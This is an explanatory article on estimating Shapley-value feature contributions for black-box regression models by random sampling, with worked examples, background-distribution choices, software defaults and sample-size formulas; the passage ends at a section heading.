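# Sampling-based feature contributions for black-box regression models: computing them and reading their mean and standard deviation

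## What a feature contribution is and why all subsets of features are varied

A regression model takes several numbers, called features, and predicts one number. For example, it might predict the price of a flat from its floor area and age, or the strength of concrete from the proportions of its mix. An instance is one row of feature values for which the model gives a prediction. Some regression models are simple enough to understand by reading them, but most neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees are not. An analyst can treat such a model as a black box, querying it for predictions without examining its inner workings. Feature contributions measure how much each feature value raised or lowered a prediction relative to the model's average prediction.

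Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, developed a general method for computing these contributions. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) presented it for classifiers, models that assign an instance to a class, and later papers extended it to regression. The method only changes a model's inputs and records how the output responds, so it does not depend on the type of model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argued that if an explanation method works for only one type of model, a user who switches to a better model of another type also has to switch explanation methods and learn to read the new one.

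### Contributions in a linear model

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, start from a simple model: f(x1, x2) = 2x1 − 3x2 + 4. Both features are uniform on [−1, 1], so every value in that range is equally likely. The predictions run from −1 to 9. Their expectation, E[f], is the average over all instances, weighted by how likely each instance is, and here it equals 4. The variance, which is the mean squared distance from that average, is 13/3 if the two features vary independently. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.08 and is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the predictions. A prediction of 6 is therefore about one standard deviation above average.

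Now take the instance (1/2, 1/3). In a linear model with coefficients β_i, the contribution of feature i is

φ_i(x) = β_i(x_i − E[X_i]),

where x_i is the feature's value in this instance and E[X_i] is its average value. Both averages are 0, so the first feature contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1 and the second −3 × 1/3 = −1. The prediction is 4, exactly the average, and someone who saw only the output would take the instance for an unremarkable one. In fact two equal pushes in opposite directions cancel out.

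Subtracting the average makes explicit what a feature value is compared with. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that the plain product β_i·x_i is also a reasonable attribution, but that it implicitly compares the feature value with zero. Zero is a strange comparison for something like a person's height. Subtracting the average also makes the contribution depend on the background distribution, from which replacement feature values are drawn. With the same model, the floor area of the same flat can have a large positive contribution against a background of city studios and a negative one against country houses.

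The linear formula for φ_i involves only feature i because a linear model is additive, meaning it is a sum of functions of single features. No feature's effect depends on another, so a given value contributes the same amount in every instance that has it. Models that need explaining usually contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and the linear formula has no direct counterpart for them.

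### Changing one feature at a time

With a black box there is no coefficient to look up. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, and separately Lemaire and colleagues, proposed much the same substitute. Keep every value of the instance except that of feature i, replace that one value with random draws, average the resulting predictions, and subtract the average from the original prediction:

φ_i(x) = f(x) − E[f(x1, …, X_i, …, xn)].

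For an additive model, the terms of all the other features cancel, so this reproduces the linear answer. It also takes little computation, since only one feature varies at a time.

Varying one feature at a time fails even for the model x1 OR x2, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. At (1, 1) the prediction is 1. Redrawing x1 leaves the prediction at 1 because x2 is still 1, so the first feature's contribution is 0. The second feature's contribution is 0 for the same reason. But three of the four equally likely instances give 1, so the average prediction is 3/4, and neither contribution accounts for any of the 1/4 difference between the prediction at (1, 1) and the average.

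The contributions can also add up to too much. For x1 AND x2 at (1, 1), the average prediction is 1/4, and redrawing either feature alone lowers the prediction from 1 to 1/2 on average. Each feature therefore receives 1/2, for a total of 1, but the prediction is only 3/4 above average. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2018) explain in *Explaining the Predictions of an Arbitrary Prediction Model* that a method that does not account for all interactions can divide more, or less, among the features than there is to divide.

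The same problem occurs with trained models. In the artificial data set Monks1, the class is 1 if the first two features are equal or if the fifth feature is 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a neural network that learned both conditions and then explained an instance that met both. Changing any single feature leaves at least one condition true, so the prediction does not change. A method that changes one feature at a time would therefore give every feature a contribution of 0, including the three that matter.

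### Varying every subset

The way out is to ask what the model predicts on average when only some of the instance's values are known, and to ask it for every possible group of features. Write Q for a group of features and Δ(Q) for the difference that knowing their values makes:

Δ(Q) = E[f when the values in Q are known] − E[f].

When no feature values are known, Δ is 0. When all of them are known, Δ is f(x) − E[f], the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. In *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013) aim to divide this difference among the features.

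The next step is to find the interaction I(Q), the part of Δ(Q) that the smaller groups inside Q don't account for. It equals Δ(Q) minus the interactions of all those smaller groups. For a single feature there is nothing to subtract, so I and Δ are equal. The four rows below show the full calculation for x1 OR x2 at (1, 1).

| Known values | Average prediction | Δ | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
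| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

Either value alone determines the answer, so each explains the full 1/4. Together they also explain only 1/4, which is 1/4 less than the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction is −1/4. The negative interaction here measures the redundancy between the two values.

Finally, the features in a group split that group's interaction equally. Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify this by noting that the interaction would not exist if any member were missing, so all members are equally responsible. In the OR model, each feature receives its own 1/4 plus half of the −1/4 interaction, or 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, and the two contributions add up to the missing 1/4. In the AND model, the interaction is +1/4, so each feature receives 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the total is the required 3/4.

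### The Shapley value

Substituting the interactions back into this rule gives a formula in terms of Δ alone:

φ_i(x) = Σ w(Q) · [Δ(Q ∪ {i}) − Δ(Q)], with w(Q) = |Q|! (n − |Q| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every group Q of features that excludes feature i, |Q| is the number of features in the group, and n is the number of features in the model. The bracket is the change in the average prediction when the value of feature i is added to the known values of the features in Q. If the instance's values are revealed one at a time in a random order, the average prediction shifts by some amount when the value of feature i appears. The contribution is the mean of that shift over all n! orders, and the weight w(Q) is the share of orders in which exactly the features in Q come before i. In the OR model, the first value revealed moves the average prediction from 3/4 to 1, and the second doesn't change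 it. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each contributes half of 1/4, or 1/8.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953. It has since become "a central solution concept in cooperative game theory" (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*), the study of how groups of players share what they earn together. Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, explains it with a shared taxi. Riding alone, Alice would pay $15, Bob $25 and Charlie $38, and the ride for all three costs $51. Each passenger's share is the amount they add to the fare, averaged over the six possible orders of boarding. This gives $5.50 for Alice, $15.50 for Bob and $30 for Charlie. When the formula is applied to a model, the features replace the passengers and Δ replaces the fare.

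Shapley proved that only one way of sharing has the following four properties, here in terms of predictions:

- The contributions add up to f(x) − E[f], the difference between this prediction and the average one. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- If two features shift the average prediction by the same amount whatever other values are known, they receive the same contribution (symmetry).
- A feature that never shifts the average prediction, whatever other values are known, receives 0 (the dummy property).
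- If the model is the sum of two models, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two (additivity).

The one-feature method fails the first of these, as the OR and AND models show. The uniqueness proof is a strong argument for Shapley values over other ways of dividing Δ, but it assumes Δ is already defined. As Chen and colleagues stress, a model becomes a cooperative game only once someone decides what it means for a feature to be absent, and that decision changes the contributions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko changed their own definition over time. In 2009 they retrained the model without the absent features. In 2010 they averaged over all possible values of those features, treating each value as equally likely. By 2013 they were averaging over a distribution in which the features are independent, which can cause problems when the features in the data are related.

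*Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, notes that players in a game want to split a payoff, whereas someone studying a model wants to know how the features affect the prediction. If the model is not additive, additive shares may mislead. In the OR model, two contributions of 1/8 are a fair split, but nobody could infer from them that either value alone would have been enough, and an additive model could produce the same pair. This is one reason to look at how a feature's effect varies across many instances.

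Varying every subset of features takes a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Two features have four subsets, ten have 1,024, and fifty have more than a thousand trillion, so for models with more than a few features Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the contributions by random sampling.

### From the first papers to SHAP

The method developed over about six years. In *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2008) tested the one-feature method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, found several shortcomings and proposed a replacement that used interactions. The three researchers then extended the idea to all subsets of features in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja, 2009). That version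 was slow because it had to go through every subset and train a model for each. In their 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed that their contributions were Shapley values and replaced the full calculation with sampling on a single trained model.

*A General Method for Visualizing and Explaining Black-Box Regression Models* (2011) extended the explanations to regression and used them to compare models and find the models' errors. The 2013 paper covered both classification and regression, improved the sampling, and added a curve for each feature that plots the feature's average contribution against its value.

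For some years few people took the method up. Molnar suggests this was because interest in explaining models was still small, the papers came without code, and the estimation was too slow for images or text. That changed after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP values are also Shapley values, with the average prediction as their "base value". Lundberg and Lee list the Ljubljana method among their predecessors under the name "Shapley sampling values". They proved that several existing explanation methods share one form, and they contributed a new estimator that needs fewer model evaluations and an open-source Python package. Molnar attributes much of SHAP's spread to the package. By 2022 Chen and colleagues could compare 24 distinct algorithms for estimating Shapley values of features, and *Statistical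 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) ranks Shapley values among the most popular approaches to explaining models.

The older approach is still used because it is fast. *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, on R-universe, describes an R package that includes the 2008 method as EXPLAIN, with a warning that it may miss redundant explanations, and the slower all-subsets method as IME.

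### A running example

The OR model is too small to show everything the method does, and the linear one has no interactions. A slightly larger regression model fills the gap:

f(x1, x2, x3, x4) = x1·x2 + x3.

All four features are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. The features x1 and x2 affect the prediction only through their product, while x3 acts on its own. The model ignores x4, which is included to check that a method assigns an irrelevant feature a contribution of zero. The predictions have mean 0 and standard deviation 2/3.

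Because the model is so simple, the four properties are enough to find the exact contributions without the formula. Additivity lets us treat the terms x1·x2 and x3 separately. The term x3 involves only the third feature, so that feature's contribution is x3. For the term x1·x2, knowing only one of the two features leaves the average prediction at 0, because the other feature averages 0. The two features are symmetric, so each receives x1·x2/2. The fourth feature receives 0 by the dummy property.

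At the instance (0.8, 0.5, −0.3, 0.9) the prediction is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The contributions are 0.2, 0.2, −0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.1, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction of 0. Changing one feature at a time would credit each of x1 and x2 with the whole product, giving contributions of 0.4, 0.4, −0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.5 instead of 0.1.

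## Estimating the contributions to a single prediction

The four properties determined the contributions in the running example because its formula is short and known. With a black-box model, an analyst has only the Shapley formula and the ability to request predictions. That is enough to calculate the contributions exactly when there are only a handful of features. For models with more features, Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced the exact calculation with random draws that need only two predictions each.

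### Why the exact calculation is too slow

The formula runs over 2^n groups of features, and each Δ(Q) also takes many model evaluations. Most models cannot make a prediction with some inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill in the missing features with every combination of values they can take, run the model on each one and average the predictions. With 20 features that have ten possible values each, there are about a million groups, and the average for the group with no known values runs over 10^20 instances.

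Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general. This means no known method can do it for every game in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of players. Some types of model allow faster methods. TreeSHAP, for example, uses the structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values efficiently, but it works only on tree-based models.

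### Averaging over orders

The first cost, the number of groups, becomes manageable if the contribution is written as a mean over orders of the features:

φ_i(x) = (1/n!) Σ_O [Δ(Pre_i(O) ∪ {i}) − Δ(Pre_i(O))]

Here O runs over all n! orders, and Pre_i(O) is the group of features that come before feature i in O. This equals the earlier formula because w(Q) is the share of orders in which exactly the features in Q come before i. Out of n! orders, there are |Q|! ways to order the features in Q and, for each, (n − |Q| − 1)! ways to order the features after i.

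For an exact calculation this form is worse than the original, since ten features have 1,024 groups but 3,628,800 orders. But every order counts equally, so the contribution is a plain average, which a random sample can estimate. The idea is much older than its use on prediction models. Mann and Shapley applied random sampling to voting games for the US electoral college in 1960, and Castro and colleagues gave a more general analysis in 2009.

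A single order is not enough, because a feature's contribution can change with the order. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* explains a random forest's prediction of Titanic survival for an eight-year-old boy in first class, using 25 random orders. The boy's age raises the prediction in all 25. His fare and his class raise it in some orders and lower it in others, because the two features interact.

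### One random draw

The second cost remains, because each Δ is itself an average over the missing features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko dealt with this by sampling the missing values together with the order. Let w be an instance from the background distribution and p(w) its probability. If the features are independent, Δ(Q) is the average, over all w, of the change in the prediction when the values in Q switch from those of w to those of x. When one Δ is subtracted from another, the prediction for the unchanged w cancels, which leaves

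φ_i(x) = (1/n!) Σ_O Σ_w p(w) · [f(w with x's values for Pre_i(O) and i) − f(w with x's values for Pre_i(O))].

This is one average over pairs of an order and a background instance, so the analyst can draw pairs at random. To estimate φ_i(x):

1. Draw an order O of the features, with all orders equally likely.
2. Draw an instance w from the background distribution.
3. Build a first hybrid instance. It takes its values from x for feature i and the features before it in O, and from w for the features after it.
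4. Build a second hybrid that is identical except that feature i also has its value from w.
5. Query the model on both and subtract the second prediction from the first. The result is one sampled difference.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 m times and average the sampled differences.

In the running example, f = x1·x2 + x3 and x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with x4 left out because the model ignores it. Suppose the draw for feature 1 gives w = (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2) and the order 3, 1, 2. Only feature 3 comes before feature 1, so the first hybrid is (0.5, 0.8, 0.5), and its prediction is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The second hybrid is (−0.4, 0.8, 0.5), and its prediction is −0.32 + 0.5 = 0.18. The sampled difference is 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72.

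The exact contributions at this instance are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.5. They add up to the prediction of 0.75 because the average prediction is 0. The draw for feature 1 is therefore almost six times too large. When feature 2 comes after feature 1, as it did here, the sampled difference is (0.5 − w1)·w2, which averages 0 over the background. When feature 2 comes first, the sampled difference is (0.5 − w1)·0.5, which averages 0.25. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall mean is 0.125, although a single draw can fall anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5.

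### Why the estimate is unbiased, and where independence comes in

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible draws equals the true value. Here each pair of an order and a background instance has probability p(w)/n! of being drawn, which is its weight in the double sum. A single sampled difference therefore has expected value φ_i(x), and so does the mean of any number of them. The mean is thus an unbiased estimate, and drawing more samples reduces its scatter around φ_i(x).

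The model x1 OR x2 at (1, 1) is a good check. The sampled difference for the first feature is 1 if x1 comes first in the order and w = (0, 0), and 0 otherwise. It is 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so the draws average to the correct contribution of 1/8, although no single draw equals it.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, does not have this guarantee. It estimates the contributions by fitting a regression to randomly chosen groups of features. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that some random choices leave this regression without a unique solution, so it is unclear whether the estimator is biased. In their small numerical examples, the bias was negligible.

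Replacing Δ requires the features to be independent. Δ(Q) uses the average prediction given the known values, and those values may give information about the missing ones. For example, a flat of 200 square metres probably has more than one room. The algorithm takes the number of rooms from w regardless of the floor area in x, which gives the right average only if the two are independent. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore restricted their 2013 derivation to distributions with independent features. When features are related, a hybrid can be unlike any real instance, which *RelShap* (2026) describes as "off the data manifold".

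Within that restriction the algorithm handles continuous features directly, because it uses values as they come instead of first dividing the range into intervals.

### One order for all the features

As described so far, the algorithm starts afresh for each feature, so explaining one prediction takes 2·m·n model evaluations. That grows in proportion to the number of features instead of doubling with each one. Mitchell and colleagues describe a saving of nearly half. Start from w, switch the features to their values in x one at a time in the drawn order, and credit each change in the prediction to the feature that has just switched. Each prediction then serves twice, and one order costs n + 1 evaluations instead of 2n. With the same w and order as before:

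| Instance | Prediction | Change | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2) = w | −0.12 | | |
| (−0.4, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.30 | feature 3 |
| (0.5, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.72 | feature 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = x | 0.75 | −0.15 | feature 2 |

The changes add up to f(x) − f(w), which is 0.87 here. If the analyst averages them over a fixed set of background instances, the estimated contributions therefore add up exactly to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over that set. Estimates that use separate draws for each feature usually add up to slightly more or less than that total.

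A second refinement is to go through the same order in reverse as well and average the two results. In the reverse order 2, 1, 3, the changes are 0.12 for feature 2, 0.45 for feature 1 and 0.30 for feature 3. The averages are 0.585, −0.015 and 0.30 for features 1, 2 and 3, which are the exact Shapley values for a comparison with this particular w. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order and its reverse give the exact values if no interaction involves more than two features. In the running example, all the remaining randomness therefore comes from the choice of w.

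This shortcut is not exact for larger interactions. Mayer and Wüthrich tried one order and its reverse on a game with five players, in which the first two interact only with each other and the last three interact in a more complicated way. The estimates for the first two players were exact. For the other three, they were −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, against exact values of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78. These three estimates still had the correct sum, so the only error was in how that sum was divided among the players.

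### What the background makes the number mean

The choice of background distribution can change every contribution. Three backgrounds give three quite different explanations of the running example at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5):

| Background | Average prediction | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each feature uniform on [−1, 1] | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| each feature uniform on [0, 1] | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
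| the single instance (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2) | −0.12 | 0.585 | −0.015 | 0.30 |

All three rows are correct. Against the second background, the instance is average in every feature, so there is nothing to explain. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background as part of the quantity to be estimated. Two analysts who use different backgrounds are estimating different quantities, so drawing more samples will not make their results agree.

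Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a uniform distribution in their 2010 paper because they wanted to make no assumption about which values matter and were "equally interested in each feature value's contribution". The drawback is that rare values count as much as common ones. If floor areas in the data run from 20 to 400 square metres, the average includes many very large flats, so an ordinary flat of 70 square metres receives a large negative contribution for its size.

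The looser condition in the 2013 paper (cited as 2014 in many software packages, after the date of the journal issue) lets each feature follow its actual frequencies, so the typical flat in the background has an ordinary size. But the background still combines sizes, ages and numbers of rooms at random, so the average prediction includes predictions for flats that nobody would build.

Most software uses rows of a data set as the background instances. The contributions then explain how the prediction differs from the average prediction for those rows. Because the missing features come from the same row, they keep their relations to one another, but not to the known values from x. Drawing whole rows instead of separate columns can change the contributions considerably. Suppose x1 and x2 are each uniform on [−1, 1] but equal in every row of the data. Drawing the two columns separately still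 gives feature 1 a contribution of 1/8 at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Drawing whole rows raises the average prediction from 0 to 1/3 and changes the contribution to −1/24.

Contributions of this kind are now often called marginal Shapley values (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025). Conditional Shapley values instead draw the missing features from their distribution given the known ones. This follows the original definition of Δ but requires estimating that distribution for every group. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most commonly used packages compute the marginal kind. The R package shapr estimates the conditional kind (*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, 2026).

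Another option is a single reference instance, such as all zeros or the median of each feature. This needs only one prediction per group, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the result is very sensitive to the reference, and tabular data rarely has a neutral one. A natural reference is easier to find for images, such as a blank picture for a handwritten digit.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends choosing the background to fit the question. Someone who wants to know why a flat costs more than others in its district should use flats from that district, and someone comparing it with the whole city should use flats from across the city. This also seems the best advice for people reading contributions, because a contribution has no definite meaning unless its background is stated.

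Using a random subset of the data as the background saves time, but the background then changes with each draw. Hwang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP twice, with 100 background rows each time, to explain why a neural network refused an applicant a loan. The model and applicant were the same, but the two runs had none of their three most important features in common. Part of the variation may come from the random choice of feature groups, which the experiment did not fully control. Using a few cluster centres as the background made the results more stable across runs, but they could differ sharply from those for the full training data.

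### Current software

Four implementations have the following defaults:

| Function | Background | Sampling effort |
|---|---|---|
| ExplainPrediction, method "IME" (R) | artificial instances from a generator fitted to the data | depends on two error settings, both 0.05, with at most 1,000 iterations |
| shap, SamplingExplainer (Python) | rows of a data set that the user supplies | 2n + 2,048 model evaluations per prediction |
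| shap, PermutationExplainer (Python) | rows of a data set that the user supplies | 10 orders, each in both directions |
| kernelshap, permshap() (R) | supplied rows, or 200 random rows of the data to be explained | exact for up to 8 features, otherwise until the standard errors are small enough |

ExplainPrediction comes from the Ljubljana group. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes three ways to generate the background instances. The default uses a random forest, the second uses a type of neural network, and the third, "indAttr", generates each feature independently. Only indAttr matches the assumption in the 2013 derivation, so users have to select it to get that version. The manual on R-universe describes the method as reasonably fast for up to a few dozen features. The output includes the standard deviation of each explanation and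 the number of iterations. Robnik-Šikonja also advises trying the faster one-feature method, EXPLAIN, on a sample of instances and switching to it if the results agree, since in his experience the two are usually similar. He gives no figures for this, and the OR model shows that EXPLAIN can fail badly.

According to SHAP's documentation, the sampling explainer extends the 2010 algorithm and assumes independent features. Because it only samples from the background, the background can be the whole training set. The permutation explainer goes through complete feature orders forwards and backwards, as in the running example, and evaluates the model on every background row at each step. For four features and 100 rows, one order in both directions takes 1,000 predictions. Users often reduce the background first, and SHAP's sample() function for this draws 100 rows by default.

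In R, *permshap* uses the same forward and backward scheme but adds standard errors and stops early when they are small. Its exact mode is exact only with respect to the chosen background rows. With eight features and 200 background rows, it needs about 51,000 predictions per explained instance, which is why sampling is used beyond that point. The fastshap package implements the 2013 algorithm, according to Greenwell's *Fast Approximate Shapley Values*. An example in the fastshap documentation explains why a model gives a passenger named Jack Dawson a low chance of surviving the Titanic. With 300 repetitions, the largest contributions are −0.139 for his sex, −0.069 for his class and −0.033 for his age.

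## Choosing how many samples to draw

The fastshap estimate for Jack Dawson's age, −0.033, is the average of 300 sampled differences. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average has a standard error of about 0.02, and a 95% confidence interval for the contribution runs from −0.078 to 0.012. In that case, 300 repetitions are too few to tell whether his age lowered the prediction. The number needed depends on how much the sampled differences vary and how large an error the user can accept.

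### The standard error and the sample size

Let σ_i² be the variance of one sampled difference for feature i. The m draws are independent, so their sum has variance m·σ_i². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², which leaves σ_i²/m. The standard error of the estimated contribution is the square root of this:

σ_i/√m

Drawing more samples shrinks the standard error but not σ_i, which depends only on the model, the instance and the background.

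The average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. It falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true contribution 95% of the time and within 2.576 standard errors 99% of the time. Write Z for this multiplier and e for the largest acceptable error. Setting Z·σ_i/√m equal to e and solving for m gives

m = Z²σ_i²/e².

Because e is squared, halving the error takes four times as many samples. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so a feature with a given σ_i needs the same number of samples in a large model as in a small one.

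In the running example at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the sampled difference for feature 1 is equally likely to be (0.5 − w1)·0.5 or (0.5 − w1)·w2, depending on the order. The average of (0.5 − w1)² is 7/12 and the average of w2² is 1/3, so the mean squared difference is 7/12 × (1/4 + 1/3)/2 = 0.1701. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.125², leaves σ² = 0.1545. Keeping the error for feature 1 below 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 10,250 samples.

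Feature 3 needs more than twice as many samples, about 22,100, even though it doesn't interact with any other feature. Its sampled difference is 0.5 − w3, which has the same variance as w3, 1/3.

The 99% confidence level applies to one contribution at a time. A user who wants 99% confidence that all 20 contributions in an explanation are within the margin can raise Z to 3.48, which takes about 1.8 times as many samples.

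In practice σ_i is unknown, and the analyst has to estimate it from the draws. A program can do this without storing them. It keeps a running mean M and a running sum S of squared deviations, both starting at 0, and updates them after the k-th difference V:

M_new = M + (V − M)/k

S_new = S + (V − M)(V − M_new)

The estimated variance is S/(k − 1). Štrumbelj and Kononenko used an incremental method of this kind from Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*.

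A trial run that is too short can make an estimate look more precise than it is. For x1 OR x2 at (1, 1), a sampled difference is 0 with probability 7/8 and 1 otherwise. Ten draws have a 26% chance of all being 0, which would make the estimated standard error 0. With 100 draws, the chance is about one in 630,000.

### Sample sizes for classifiers

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the formula to class probabilities in 2010. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so a sampled difference lies between −1 and 1. The variance of the differences is therefore at most 1, and it equals 1 only when half of them are −1 and half are 1. In that worst case, keeping the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 65,000 samples per feature.

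Trained models needed far fewer samples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained eight types of classifier on 23 data sets and drew 50,000 samples per feature to measure the variances. The highest variance of any feature in a data set ranged from 0.03 for a medical data set with 279 features to 0.44 for an artificial chessboard problem. The formula gives about 2,000 and 29,000 samples for these two features. Artificial data sets with sharp rules tended to produce higher variances than real ones, and in most data sets the highest variance came from a neural network.

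They also compared estimates with exact contributions on artificial data sets small enough for the exact calculation. About a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error, and with more than 10,000 all the estimates were very close to the exact values. If a feature's sampled contributions have a variance of 0.1, a thousand samples give a 99% margin of error of about 0.026, which is less than three percentage points when the model predicts a probability.

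The variance of the sampled differences depends on how much the model has learned. A model that has learned nothing gives nearly the same prediction everywhere, so the differences hardly vary and a few samples are enough. An overfitted model can need many samples even if its training data are pure noise, because the method explains what the model has learned, whether or not it is true.

Data sets with more features did not necessarily require more samples in total. The total is proportional to the sum of σ_i² over all features, and the highest sum for each data set lay between 0.14 and 1.62. The highest sum was 0.28 for the data set with 279 features and 0.96 for an artificial problem with six. However, large models can take longer to make each prediction. On a 2 GHz laptop, most explanations took less than a minute, but one explanation of a boosted model with 279 features took over an hour.

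### Sample sizes for regression models

The bound of 1 does not apply to regression, where the output can be in any unit. If all predictions lie within an interval of length R, a sampled difference lies between −R and R, and its variance is at most R². The interval must also include the predictions for hybrid instances, which can be more extreme than those for any real row.

The worst-case sample size is then Z²R²/e². If the acceptable error is 1% of R, R cancels out and the sample size is the same as for a classifier with an error of 0.01. An error of 0.01 in the model's own units can be much too strict for a flat's price in euros and much too loose for a model whose predictions all lie between 0 and 0.05.

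The bound is not much help in planning. Predictions in the running example range from −2 to 2, so R is 4 and the variance bound is 16. The worst-case formula then gives more than a million samples to keep the error below 0.01, about a hundred times as many as feature 1 needs. A trial run of a few hundred draws usually gives a much better idea of how many samples are needed.

The acceptable error can also be a percentage of the contribution. In the speed tests of their 2013 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko allowed a 5% chance of an error above 1% of the contribution. For feature 1 of the running example, whose contribution is 0.125, this takes about 380,000 samples. If a contribution is exactly zero, no number of samples is enough unless every sampled difference is zero.

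Setting the error tolerance as a fraction of the standard deviation of the predictions is often more practical. In the running example, that standard deviation is 2/3. Estimating feature 1's contribution with an error of at most 2% of that standard deviation, at 95% confidence, takes about 3,300 samples.

### Giving more samples to features that vary more

Since σ_i differs between features, giving each feature the same number of samples is wasteful. In their 2013 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed an adaptive method. It first draws a minimum number of samples for every feature and estimates the variances. It then assigns each new sample to the feature whose expected error would fall the most. If the aim is to minimise the total squared error, the expected reduction from one more sample for feature i is

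σ_i²/m_i − σ_i²/(m_i + 1),

where m_i is the number of samples the feature already has. For total absolute error, the reduction is proportional to σ_i/√m_i − σ_i/√(m_i + 1). Choosing one sample at a time in this way is also the best choice overall, because each further sample for a feature helps less than the one before.

Suppose all four features in the running example have 100 samples each and the analyst knows the true variances. The method minimising squared error then gives the next 48 samples to feature 3 before any go to the others. In the long run, the shares settle in proportion to σ_i for squared error and σ_i^(2/3) for absolute error:

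| Feature | Contribution | σ_i² | Share, squared error | Share, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.1545 | 29% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.1545 | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3333 | 42% | 39% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With M samples split equally over the four features, the expected total squared error is 2.57/M. The first rule lowers this by 28%, to 1.86/M. Giving no samples to x4 would lower it by 25% on its own. The second rule lowers the expected absolute error by 14% compared with an equal split. Neither rule gives every feature the same standard error, which would require shares proportional to σ_i².

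Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested two improvements to the basic algorithm, adaptive sampling and quasi-random sampling. Ordinary random points leave clumps and gaps by chance, whereas a quasi-random sequence, such as the Sobol sequence they used, fills the space more evenly. They ran the algorithm with neither improvement, with each alone and with both on every suitable pair of data set and model, and compared the approximation errors at the same number of samples.

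Adaptive sampling and quasi-random sampling both lowered the error, and using them together worked best. Adaptive sampling helped much more. With adaptive sampling alone, computing all the contributions to a prediction was fast enough for real-time use with a few dozen features.

### Using one order for all features

Reusing each order for all n features reduces the number of predictions per order from 2n to n + 1. Different orders are still independent, so the standard error for each feature is still σ_i/√m, where m is now the number of orders. But every feature then gets the same number of samples, so this approach does not combine directly with adaptive allocation.

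The better choice depends on how many features the model ignores. For E predictions in total, the expected squared error in the running example is 5.14/E with separate draws and an equal split, 3.72/E with separate draws and adaptive shares, and 3.21/E with one order for all features. With one more unused feature, the error from using one order would rise to 3.85/E, while the adaptive error would stay the same, not counting the predictions used in the trial run. Reusing each order therefore suits models that use most of their features, and adaptive sampling suits models that ignore many of them.

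Another way to reduce the error is to choose the orders more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues note that pairing each order with its reverse helps if the two tend to err in opposite directions. They also tested methods that spread the orders out as evenly as possible. One of these, kernel herding, picks each new order to be unlike those already chosen. Under certain conditions, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. Another method treats orders as points on a sphere and picks sets of points at right angles to one another. In tests on boosted decision trees and image models, their methods had lower error than existing ones for the same number of model evaluations.

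Such methods reduce only the error that comes from sampling the orders. In the running example, averaging over all orders for each background instance would lower feature 1's variance from 0.155 to 0.069, but feature 3's would stay at 0.333, because all of it comes from the random draw of w. If an order and its reverse use the same w, the two differences for feature 3 are identical, so the second adds no information. Carefully chosen orders are most useful when the background is a single reference instance or a small fixed set of rows.

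### Correcting the estimate with a simpler model

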